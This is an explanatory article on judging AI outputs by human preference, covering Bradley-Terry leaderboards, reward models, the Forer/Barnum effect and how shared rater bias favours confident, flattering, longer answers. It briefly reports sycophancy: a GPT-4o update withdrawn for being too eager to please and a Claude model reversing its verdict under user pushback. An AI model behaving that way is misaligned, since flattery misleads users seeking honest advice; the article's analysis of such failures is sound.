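# Preference-based evaluation where no correct answer exists

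## What preference-based evaluation measures, and what it means to have no correct answer

Preference-based evaluation means judging a piece of work by asking people which of several versions they prefer, or how good they find a single one. Companies that build AI systems use it for advice, essays, research proposals and other outputs that have no answer key. A rater's choice or score, given without a key, is called a preference judgment. It is used in place of ground truth, a correct answer that someone knows independently of the raters.

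Suppose a 41-year-old hospital pharmacist with two children and a mortgage is offered a job at a startup, with less pay, some shares and more interesting work. She asks a chatbot whether to accept and gets two replies. According to the first, she has clearly outgrown her job, people with her drive regret the risks they didn't take, and she should accept. According to the second, she hasn't mentioned how many months of funding the company has, she should find out before she resigns, and she should probably stay if it's less than a year. She has to click on the better reply. She may well like the first one more, and there is no answer key to check her choice against.

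Requests like hers are common. In a sample of about 639,000 conversations with the chatbot Claude, people wanted personal guidance in roughly 6%, and 26% of those guidance conversations concerned work and careers, according to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists what good guidance is and how to measure it as open questions.

### Ratings, choices and thumbs

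The simplest preference judgment is a single rating, where a rater sees one output and gives it a number. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), teachers, counselors and personnel staff read replies to people struggling with self-discipline and scored six statements from 1 to 7, including one on whether the reply was likely to be effective. In a pairwise choice, the rater sees two outputs and picks one. The raters in the advice study also ranked four replies from best to worst, which amounts to six pairwise choices. A thumbs up or down is a rating with only two values, which users give in passing, usually without another answer to compare.

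Many researchers trust choices more than ratings because people use rating scales differently. In the expert aesthetic judgments behind *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one expert's average score was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. When the experts chose between pairs, their individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, a modest improvement on the 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which examines language models as raters, found that comparing two answers side by side magnifies small, unimportant differences in tone and style.

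The two forms don't reliably lead to the same verdict, either. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers singly and then in pairs, and over 500 comparisons the two sets of scores were inconsistent 58% of the time. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities in each setting. The wording of the question matters too. In a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 49 raters compared replies that a language model had polished. They favored polished human replies when asked which was best overall, but polished replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o when asked which would do the most good over the next few months. So a report that "people preferred A" is incomplete unless it includes what they saw and what they were asked.

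### From votes to scores

People use preference judgments mainly to rank models on public leaderboards, train models, and decide which version of a product to release. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. They chose pairwise voting because they saw no way to hold so many strangers to one grading rubric. Companies also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so the votes can influence releases as well as rankings.

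To get from votes to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into one strength score per competitor. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a - b)))

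where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Say three chatbots have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first beats the second in 73% of votes, because the difference is 1, and the second beats the third in 73% for the same reason. The first beats the third in 88%, because the difference is 2, and the formula yields that figure even if the two have never met. In practice the calculation runs the other way: a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

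The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a Bradley-Terry ranking can't show whether any of the competitors is good. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two AI-built browser games and vote for the better one. A "both bad" vote counts as half a win for each game, exactly like a tie, so two unplayable games can affect the scores in the same way as two excellent ones.

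The other restriction is that each competitor's strength has to be a single score. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, each with its own true win rate, and the formula has to reproduce all of those rates from fifty scores. It can't if voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fang and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where no set of scores can reproduce the results.

The Bradley-Terry formula is also central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People can't read every answer a model writes during training, so developers first build a reward model to predict their preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers take a language model and alter it to output one number for each answer. They collect pairs in which a person chose one answer and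 rejected the other, put the difference between the two numbers into the formula, and adjust the model so that the formula gives a high probability to the person's choice. If the chosen answer gets 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability is 73%, and further training on that pair widens the gap. The finished reward model can score answers to questions that no rater saw.

In the second stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In practice, developers combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI decided to release the update partly because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. The company began withdrawing it three days after launch because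 the model had become too eager to please.

### Four ways to lack a correct answer

"There is no correct answer" can mean at least four things, and the pharmacist's question contains all of them.

Some questions are matters of taste. If one person would rather work in a small office than a large hospital, a colleague who feels the opposite isn't mistaken. Errors arise when someone averages preferences across people. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes six hypothetical chatbots, a to f. Sixty percent of users rank them from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley-Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f, so the top three are the chatbots the minority likes least. The paper also constructs a second population with the same pairwise percentages, and therefore the same leaderboard, in which every user's favorite is among the top three.

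Other parts are contested, such as whether she owes her children a secure income even if it means years in a job that bores her. People disagree about this as they do about offices, but here they give reasons and think the other side is wrong, and a majority vote doesn't show who is right. Some of these disagreements turn out to be about what the question means. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may read it as a wartime slur. Both answers are right on a reasonable reading, so the paper proposes accepting any answer in the set of valid ones. Making each rater pick a single option discards that set, and *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge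 Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that this loses information even if the raters make no mistakes.

Even a contested question can be answered badly. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrowed tests from economists who use surveys to value things that have no market price. They asked six language models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at various levels of annual tax. Support should fall as the tax rises, even though no one knows the right price for a clean river. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 first-round answers, including when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. A bias towards "yes" might explain this, since the order of the options never changed. The two newest models passed every such test that could be scored, but their values for the rivers averaged about four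 and six times the human estimates. Good advice needs this kind of coherence, but coherence doesn't prove that the advice is right.

Some questions are answered late or never. A founder may know in five years whether her startup survived, but she will never know how her life would have gone had she chosen differently. Even a delay of a few weeks can matter, because a vote at the end of a conversation can't measure what happens afterwards. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of them reported having followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies.

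Last, some questions have an answer today that this particular rater can't check. Suppose one reply assures the pharmacist that her hospital can't enforce the clause in her contract against joining a competitor. An employment lawyer could quickly confirm or refute that, but she can't, so a false claim wouldn't lower her rating of the reply. Raters most need outside help with questions like this, and often they have turned to a chatbot because they don't have that help. Anthropic found people telling Claude that they used AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Overall scores do little to expose such errors. When *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) related raters' overall scores to ten types of error, refusals to answer weighed most, and factual mistakes and inconsistencies far less.

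Waiting can help answer the question about the startup's survival, and a lawyer can help with the one about the contract, but neither helps with the question about offices. A single click on the better reply doesn't distinguish between these three kinds of question.

### What "truthful" can still mean

Even when there is no answer key for the whole reply, its checkable claims, such as the one about the contract, still need to be true. An evaluator can verify them without any new theory, though this takes effort and sometimes an expert.

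An evaluator can also ask whether the reply fits this case specifically. "People with your drive regret the risks they didn't take" would suit nearly anyone who wrote in, and people readily accept flattering generalities as accurate descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. Some rating forms are designed to catch this. For example, one item in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) covers whether a response addresses the specific facts in a person's post or gives generic advice. That item still records an impression, whereas measuring specificity requires comparing how well an output fits the case it was written for with how well it fits other cases.

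Sincerity is harder to measure, because a truthful adviser states what she believes, and whether a language model believes anything is disputed. One observable substitute is whether a model keeps its verdict when the user objects without adding any facts. In an example from Anthropic, a person asked whether their text messages were clingy, and an older Claude model flip-flopped when the person pushed back. Alexander and Kling suggest another substitute, which is whether a model's statements match its actions.

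Finally, a reply's confidence should match its evidence. The first reply to the pharmacist gives a firm yes based on one paragraph from one person, with no information about the company's finances. That is a fault whether or not the startup later thrives, and a reader can see it without waiting for the outcome.

Two replies could meet all of these criteria and still recommend opposite things. Her preference is then a good way to choose between them.

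### The case for asking people what they prefer

The aim of some work is to please people. If a game is supposed to be fun, its evaluation should measure how much players enjoy it, and an expert who overrules them has misunderstood the job. Much the same is true of jokes, bedtime stories and the tone of a chatbot.

Another argument for preference-based evaluation is that the alternatives are worse. Chiang and colleagues point out that for many complex tasks a definitive ground truth is hard, sometimes impossible, to establish, and that fixed sets of test questions can leak into training data. High scores on such tests may also be a poor guide to usefulness. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared how large models rank on a set of standard benchmarks with how they rank by preferred helpfulness. The two rankings agreed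 on 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. However, the preferences came from a reward model rather than people, so the result shows a gap between two proxies for usefulness but not which proxy is better.

Users also know things that no examiner knows. The pharmacist can tell whether she understood a reply, whether it took account of what she wrote, and whether she is likely to act on it. Kumar and colleagues used human raters for roughly this reason, since automated scoring can miss the perceptions that decide whether anyone takes the advice. Chiang and colleagues found that their visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This eases the worry that visitors vote carelessly, but it is weaker evidence against a bias that experts and visitors share.

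Even when the only aim is to please users, evaluators still have to decide when to ask them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users left them feeling about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than one that avoided it. Over a month of conversations, the relationship-seeking AI had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health.

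## Why people rate vague, flattering readings as accurate

Clinical psychologists had trouble with preference judgments long before chatbots existed. A psychologist who describes a patient from a personality test usually has no answer key, so an obvious check is to ask the patient whether the description is right. Bertram Forer, a psychologist at a veterans' clinic in Los Angeles, called this personal validation. In 1949 he published an experiment on his own students that shows why it fails.

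### Forer's experiment

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer recalls arguing with a graphologist who read handwriting in a night club. The graphologist thought his work was scientific because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer answered that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded.

Forer ran an experiment in his introductory psychology class. The students had asked to take a test he had designed, the Diagnostic Interest Blank, which covers the hobbies, reading, work and secret hopes of one's ideal person. Thirty-nine students filled it in, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All 39 sketches were identical, but nobody could see this because the students were sitting two seats apart for a quiz that day. Forer had taken most of the sketch's 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

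The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the test revealed personality, and then how well the sketch described their own. Sixteen gave the sketch a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, an average of about 4.3. They then marked each of the sketch's 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average. When Forer read the first statement aloud and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

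Later accounts often leave out the students' ratings of the test itself, which are odder than their ratings of the sketch. All but one student gave the test a 4 or a 5, and these ratings had no significant relationship to the number of statements a student had accepted. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer didn't prove that there was no relationship, because with 39 students and nearly all the ratings at the top of the scale, he would probably have missed a modest one. Still, his students approved of the test on very little evidence, and some did so even though their own results counted against it.

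Ratings of the sketch rose only loosely with the number of statements students accepted. Sixteen students called the sketch perfect, but only two in the class had accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 gave full marks to a description they had partly rejected or doubted. Forer concluded that personal validation misleads more when people judge a description as a whole than when they judge each statement separately, which is an early argument for item-by-item rating. He didn't test the two methods on separate groups, and his students were also lenient with the individual statements. Still, their answers to those statements differed in ways that the overall ratings don't show. Thirty-eight of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, 18 that their sexual adjustment had presented problems, and only 12 that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

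Three weeks later Forer pretended to have erased the names from the rating sheets and asked the 32 students present to write down their ratings from memory. Sixteen had given the sketch a 5, but only eight remembered doing so, and nobody remembered a higher rating than they had given. By then they all knew about the trick, and Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Asking people afterwards how impressed they had been would have made the effect look smaller.

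### Why acceptance carries so little information

In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1956) proposed the term "Barnum effect" for test-based descriptions that fit a patient largely because they are trivial. He borrowed the phrase from his colleague Donald Paterson, who used to speak of personality description "after the manner of P. T. Barnum", the circus owner. Meehl added that a few specific and perhaps mistaken claims can go unnoticed among many that are safe for almost any patient. A Barnum statement seems personal but is true of, or accepted by, almost everyone.

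Meehl complained that clinicians ignored base rates, meaning how common a trait is in the group they are describing. He knew of an outpatient clinic that had treated about 5,000 people in eight years without a suicide. A psychologist there could have written "not suicidal" on every file and been right every time, without testing anyone. In another of his examples, one patient in ten is brain-damaged, and a test detects 80% of those patients but wrongly flags 15% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 80 who have brain damage and 135 who don't, so a positive result is wrong more often than right.

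The same arithmetic works for a reader's approval. Suppose that 95% of the people a statement was written for accept it, and that 93% of other people accept it too. The likelihood ratio compares the probability of a "yes" in the two cases:

0.95 / 0.93 ≈ 1.02

Suppose 95% of a vague statement's intended readers accept it, and so do 93% of other people. If an evaluator starts with a 50% chance that the statement was written for this reader, a "yes" raises that chance to about 50.5%. Accepting thirteen such statements, each independently of the rest, raises it only to 57%. If 60% of intended readers and 10% of other people accept a more specific statement, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a single "yes" raises the chance from 50% to 86%. But an evaluator who simply counts approvals from intended readers will prefer the vague statement, by 95 to 60.

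The first reply to the pharmacist, which says that people with her drive regret the risks they didn't take, probably has numbers like 95 and 93. The second reply's point about months of funding would puzzle most people who asked a chatbot for advice. If she agrees with the first reply, she may be right that it's true of her, but her agreement isn't evidence that the chatbot understood her case.

In Forer's class the ratio was exactly 1 because he hadn't written the sketch for any particular student. Outside a staged experiment, finding the second percentage requires showing the statement to people it wasn't written for, which is the idea behind blind matching and reversed readings. An approval rate alone doesn't measure that percentage, however high the rate or large the sample.

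### What makes people accept a reading

By the 1980s psychologists had repeated Forer's procedure dozens of times, usually by giving people a personality test, pausing to "score" it, and then giving everyone the same personality sketch. Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed this work in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and found broad agreement that people accept the sketches, but much less agreement on why.

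The simplest explanation is that the statements are true. Most people do criticize themselves at times, and Dickson and Kelly object to calling readers gullible for admitting it. Readers can easily reject a specific falsehood, such as having one brown eye and one grey, but they have nothing to compare the sketch with. Forer similarly argued that people notice a trait in themselves and overlook it in others, so they can't tell whether they have more of it than average.

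Findings conflict on whether readers who accept a sketch know that it would suit anyone. French, Fowler and colleagues, in *Belief in Astrology* (1991), gave 52 people, most of them sixth-form students, three horoscopes each. One was based on the person's own date of birth, one was someone else's, and one was Forer's sketch without the sentence about sex. The participants rated Forer's sketch at 3.69 out of 5 for accuracy, their own horoscope at 3.08 and the stranger's at 3.06. They also found Forer's sketch the most personally applicable, and 20 of the 52 took it as evidence for astrology, while 11 took their own horoscope as evidence.

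Dickson and Kelly describe a 1977 experiment in which Roger Greene asked students whether a personality sketch described them as unique persons. The students called it accurate but not unique, and realized that it would fit their classmates just as well. Harris and Greene later found that students rated a Barnum sketch as more accurate than their genuine test results but less individual. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people can distinguish accuracy from uniqueness, but perhaps only when they are asked about each separately. The scale that French and colleagues used ran from "very general" to "very applicable to you personally", so participants could not answer that the sketch was both. This is fairly encouraging for anyone designing a rating form, because asking about uniqueness as well as accuracy may show that people recognize a generic description.

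Wording may also make a reading seem accurate. In 1955 the psychologist Norman Sundberg distinguished several types of Barnum statement. Some are vague ("you enjoy a certain amount of change"), and some are double-headed, such as a claim that the reader is cheerful but sometimes depressed. Others are typical of the reader's group, like telling students that studying isn't always easy, and others are simply favorable. A double-headed statement seems hard to reject, since every reader fits one half or the other. But there is little evidence that the two-sidedness itself matters, and Dickson and Kelly leave it out of their list of conclusions. Forer's own figures don't offer much support either. Thirty-four of his students accepted that they were sociable at some times and reserved at others, but slightly more accepted the one-sided statement about self-criticism. The three most popular statements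 all contain an imprecise qualifier ("a tendency", "at times", "a certain amount"). But the least popular one, about unrealistic aspirations, also contains "some" and "tend to", so such qualifiers can't be enough to make a statement popular.

That statement was also unflattering, and there is better evidence for the effect of flattery. Sundberg had two judges review the sketches in his study. The most widely accepted sketches had five times as many favorable statements as unfavorable ones, and the least accepted had only twice as many. Several later experimenters varied how favorable a sketch was and found that people accepted the kinder version more readily. One study found no difference, but its researchers had judges score the participants' comments instead of asking the participants for ratings. When another team, and then two of the original researchers, repeated the study with direct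 ratings, participants accepted the favorable sketch more readily.

The experiments never fully separated the effect of flattery from that of accuracy. Changing "people like you" to "people dislike you" makes the statement both less pleasant and true of fewer people. Some people who seem to prefer flattery may therefore be reporting accurately that they are liked. One result suggests that flattery also makes people more likely to accept a reading, apart from its accuracy. People with a strong need for social approval accepted favorable sketches more than others did, and unfavorable ones less.

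The effect of believing that a reading is personal is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can change the label without changing the text. In 1972 Snyder and Larson told one group that a sketch was specifically for them and another group that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Base rates and flattery can't explain the difference, because both groups read the same words. Several later studies got the same result. Two others found no significant effect, though their average ratings mostly differed in the same direction.

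Prestige had little clear effect on the ratings. In one experiment, students tested their friends and gave them a Barnum sketch, which the friends rated at 4.05 on average, compared with 4.38 in an earlier experiment where a psychologist had delivered it. In another, the average was 4.6 for both a graduate student and a clinical psychologist. A sketch supposedly based on a satirical test scored 3.84 and one from a valid test 4.06, a difference that wasn't significant. Many of these groups had fewer than thirty people, so the experiments could easily have missed a small effect. People do accept bad news more readily from someone of high status. This may be because they need little persuading to accept a compliment, so a title only makes a difference when they would rather disagree.

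Accepting a sketch also increases people's faith in the test and in the person who gave it, as it did for Forer's students. Dickson and Kelly warn that clinicians may then learn from clients' praise to write vague interpretations, since some studies found that vague interpretations earn more praise than accurate, specific ones.

### Newer replications

The effect persists even though it is well known. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), Gonthier and Thomassin gave a fake online test to 2,269 psychology undergraduates over five yearly cohorts. Eighty-five percent rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work as psychologists. According to The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*, some of the questions concerned life dreams such as being a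 hero or winning the lottery, and the average rating was 3.59 on a scale of 0 to 5. Forer's students had rated his test higher, at about 4.3.

Gao and Qi (2025), in *Cognitive Mechanisms of the Barnum Effect in Personality Tests*, gave 79 university students the same description as their "result" from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. The students rated the description's accuracy at 7.46 out of 10. Those who already knew the questionnaire rated it no differently from those who didn't.

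Gao and Qi also found a correlation of 0.78 between students' belief in personality tests and their accuracy ratings, and they conclude that trust drives the effect. However, the students reported their belief after reading the description, so a description that seemed accurate could have raised their belief. An experiment in Dickson and Kelly's review suggests that this happens, because participants had a higher opinion of personality tests after receiving a Barnum sketch than before. The correlation probably reflects effects in both directions.

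### Fictitious predictions from an AI

Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, applied Forer's procedure to AI with 238 people recruited online. Participants gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test, and played a ten-round investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. They then read three predictions about their behavior as investors, one credited to an AI model, one to astrology and one to the personality test. The researchers had prepared all the predictions in advance. Half the participants read that they made decisions about money by reason rather than emotion and would earn above-average returns, while the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Each participant's three predictions opened differently, with the Moon approaching Saturn for astrology and "digital whispers" for the AI, but were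 otherwise much the same.

The participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 on how valid, reliable and useful it was, and how well it fit them personally. In the researchers' statistical model, a woman with a bachelor's degree who read a favorable prediction from the AI would rate its validity at 5.1. Crediting the prediction to astrology lowered the rating by 0.66 points, while crediting it to the personality test made no detectable difference. An unfavorable prediction lowered the rating by 1.19 points, whichever source it was credited to.

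Whether a prediction was positive therefore mattered nearly twice as much as whether it came from an AI or a horoscope. This fits the older experiments on flattery and has the same confound, since more people may really be careful with money than reckless. The source had a larger effect than the older work on prestige would suggest, perhaps partly because each participant saw all three sources side by side. This makes a difference easier to detect and may also encourage people to draw one. No participant received a genuine prediction, so the study can't show whether one would have scored higher.

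The first author's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), reports a further analysis of the same 238 people. Favorable predictions scored 36% higher than unfavorable ones on validity, 42% higher on personal fit, and 27% higher on reliability, which the questionnaire measured with statements such as "I trust the source of the prediction." Participants who got a pleasant forecast thus had a higher opinion of the forecaster, much as Forer's students did of his test.

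Lee and colleagues emphasize that people who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI. They call this "rational superstition". But the correlation could arise because each person rated nearly the same prediction three times, and some people give high ratings to everything. It's more telling that people with a stronger belief in the paranormal, measured with a separate questionnaire, also rated the AI prediction higher.

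The result for analytic thinking gives little support to the hope that careful raters will solve the problem. The researchers measured analytic thinking by combining trick questions (if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?) with a questionnaire on how much a person enjoys hard thinking. They expected analytic people to favor the AI over astrology but found no significant evidence of this. Each extra point on the combined score was associated with a validity rating for the AI's prediction that was 0.13 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.01 to 0.26. That is compatible with no effect or a small increase, but it almost rules out the possibility that analytic people found the prediction less valid. The estimated effects on reliability and usefulness ratings were close to zero.

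Specific training may protect people better than a general habit of thinking hard. In one experiment that Dickson and Kelly review, clinical psychology students found genuine test results more informative than a Barnum sketch, while first-year students couldn't tell the difference. In another, seniors majoring in psychology were consistently less impressed by a Barnum sketch than younger students minoring in it. But personnel managers, who presumably read descriptions of people at work, accepted Barnum sketches as readily as college students did.

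An AI label does not raise every rating. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants expected to do better at a pointing task when they believed an AI was helping them, although the AI was a sham. Their ratings after the task were no higher than without the sham AI. The label may have lost its effect because a pointing task lets people see how they are doing, which a personality reading doesn't.

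Ratings can also miss the effects of real personalization. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI that adapted its advice to the user's context changed people's decisions and raised their sense of having been influenced from 4.46 to 5.20. It had no detectable effect on their ratings of response quality or their trust in the AI. Lee mentions an earlier experiment in which personalized movie recommendations scored slightly lower than ordinary ones, though the difference wasn't significant. These experiments used advice or recommendations, and people may have firmer opinions about those than about their own character.

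The Barnum effect is still easiest to see in readings of character and fate. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines Chinese social media posts by people who ask the chatbot DeepSeek to tell their fortunes. Many of those who take a clear position call the readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits and overlooking what doesn't. It also points out that people are more likely to post about an astonishingly accurate reading than a dull or mistaken one, and that skeptics seldom join the discussion. A newcomer scrolling through the posts therefore sees what look like many independent confirmations.

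## How votes and ratings turn a shared bias into a confident score

Praise from a thousand people isn't strong evidence that a chatbot can tell fortunes, because their mistakes aren't independent and tend to go in the same direction. Votes on AI answers have the same problem. The margin of error around a leaderboard score shrinks as votes come in, even if the voters share a bias.

### A choice as a weighted sum

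A simple model of a preference judgment has three ingredients. Substance is whatever makes an answer good for the person who asked, such as true claims and attention to the facts of the case. Presentation is whatever sways the rater without making the answer better, such as padding, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Noise covers everything that varies from vote to vote, like a rater's mood or a slip of the mouse. The rater's impression of an answer is then

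impression = (weight on substance × substance) + (weight on presentation × presentation) + noise

and the rater picks the answer that makes the better impression. If the noise follows a suitable bell-shaped curve, the chance that A beats B is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, and an answer's score is its weighted sum without the noise. So the score already includes presentation. Votes alone can't show how much of the score comes from presentation, because only the total affects who wins.

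Real choices fit this model fairly well. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) collects human preferences between long answers to questions. A weighted sum of rubric features correctly predicted 68% of these choices, and GPT-4o predicted 69%. The other third may be noise or may depend on things neither method captured. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) examines reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference. With a paper's scores for soundness and contribution held fixed, reviewers' overall preference changed in nearly a straight line with its presentation score, as a weighted sum implies.

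The model also assumes that the features' effects add up. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this on about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors choose between two anonymous chatbots. They checked whether one formatting feature changes the effect of another, for example whether bold text matters more in an answer that also has headings. None of the ten pairs they tested showed a statistically significant interaction after they corrected for the number of tests.

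### When the rater can't check

Imagine a rater who wants to reward substance and nothing else. She can't observe it directly, so her reading of the difference between two answers is the true difference plus an error. Her best estimate of the true difference is her reading multiplied by

variance of true differences / (variance of true differences + variance of errors)

If the true differences have a variance of 1, she should multiply her estimate by 0.8 if her errors have a variance of 0.25, or by 0.2 if their variance is 4. If she can't check at all, as with the pharmacist and her contract clause, the multiplier is zero and she has to go by what she can see. A sensible rater will then put more weight on tone, length and layout, if these usually accompany good answers.

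Voters sometimes pick the wrong reply even when a question has a right answer. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took Arena votes on mathematical questions with a definite answer and kept 2,143 cases in which two language models agreed about which replies were correct. When only one reply was correct, voters picked it 74% of the time. Their mistakes involved complex formulas and intricate calculations such as taxes, discount rates and square roots. When both replies were correct, voters still named a winner 56% of the time. They also named one 79% of the time when the request was just a greeting like "hi there", though the replies often barely differed. Some of those choices must be noise. Others may reflect style, since when voters picked a winner between two correct replies, the replies tended to differ more in style than two randomly paired replies did.

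In 2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested the effect of tone by giving models, now long out of date, hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality and another marked errors, while the researchers checked a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' count isn't an unbiased standard, but it would have to be badly off to reverse that result.

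Assertiveness also correlated with the quality scores, at 0.68. The researchers point out that the causation could run either way, since people may perceive good answers as more assertive. The crowdworkers had trouble judging qualities separately. When an answer was paired with the wrong question, they marked it down for factual errors as well as for relevance, even though the mismatch didn't change whether its facts were correct.

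Two patterns in the Compar:IA votes hint that presentation matters more when raters have less to judge by. Among visitors who voted after a single exchange, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 15.8% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into 54 to 46. Among those who continued the conversation before voting, the odds were 3.1% higher. Visitors chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The second pattern comes from roughly sorting requests by keyword into nine kinds of task. Bold text had its strongest link with winning in requests for advice, at 39% higher odds. But the odds were also 28% higher for code, which people can at least try to run, so the tasks only partly fit this explanation.

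### Ten thousand votes for the worse answer

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 in substance, and B is more persuasive by 1. The raters can check very little, so their weight on substance is 0.2 and their weight on presentation is 0.6. A's score minus B's is

0.2 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.4

and the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 1/(1 + exp(0.4)) chance of winning a vote, or about 40%.

Leaderboards usually report such differences on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Converting a difference in Bradley-Terry scores to Elo points therefore means multiplying it by 400/ln(10), or about 174, which gives B a lead of about 69 points.

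After 100 votes, a typical 95% confidence interval for B's lead runs from roughly 0 to 139 points, so the winner is still uncertain. After 10,000 votes it runs from about 63 to 76, and another 10,000 votes from the same kind of people would almost certainly give the same result. But the interval accounts only for sampling noise, not for the voters' shared bias. If presentation didn't affect their votes, A would lead by about 35 points, and collecting more votes won't move the estimate toward that result.

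The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority. If each is more likely to be wrong, a larger group does worse. In this example, a single voter picks A 40% of the time, a panel of 11 picks it by majority about 25% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 2%.

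Averaged ratings behave in the same way. If every rater shares a bias and the remaining errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average is

bias² + (variance of the noise / number of raters)

If people overrate confident answers by 5 points out of 100 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20, then with 16 independent raters, bias and noise each contribute 25 to the average's expected squared error. With 1,600 raters, the noise contributes only 0.25, but the bias still contributes 25.

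Changing what raters can check changes the result. If they had an hour and a lawyer, and their weight on substance rose to 0.8, A would win 55% of votes. Differences in taste between raters do less harm than a shared bias, because the result depends on the average weight, and someone who dislikes a confident tone partly cancels out someone who loves it.

A rater's consistency is therefore a poor guide to bias. *Learning What Evaluators Value* estimates consistency and bias separately for language models that reviewed the ICLR papers. A Llama model was about as noisy as the human reviewers, but on the distance measure used, its preferences were over five times further from the humans' than a GPT model's were. This was a small case study, and it measured distance from human preferences, which may themselves be biased.

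### What people reward without being asked

The weights in the example are made up. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) estimates real ones by reanalyzing PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants, living in 35 countries, first said how important various qualities of an AI's responses were to them. The analysis uses seven of these, including being factual and informative, helpful, safe, creative and well written. The participants then held several conversations. Up to four models answered each opening request, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 ratings. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same request, so differences between people and between topics couldn't explain the results.

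They also measured twelve features of each response's text. Seven were meant to capture qualities in the survey, which didn't mention the other five. Length, one of those five, had the strongest link with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, other features being equal. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and the language of refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.1. Of the measures matched to the survey, relevance to the request added 3.7 points and coherence added 1.6, but expressions of caution, the measure for safety, added almost nothing.

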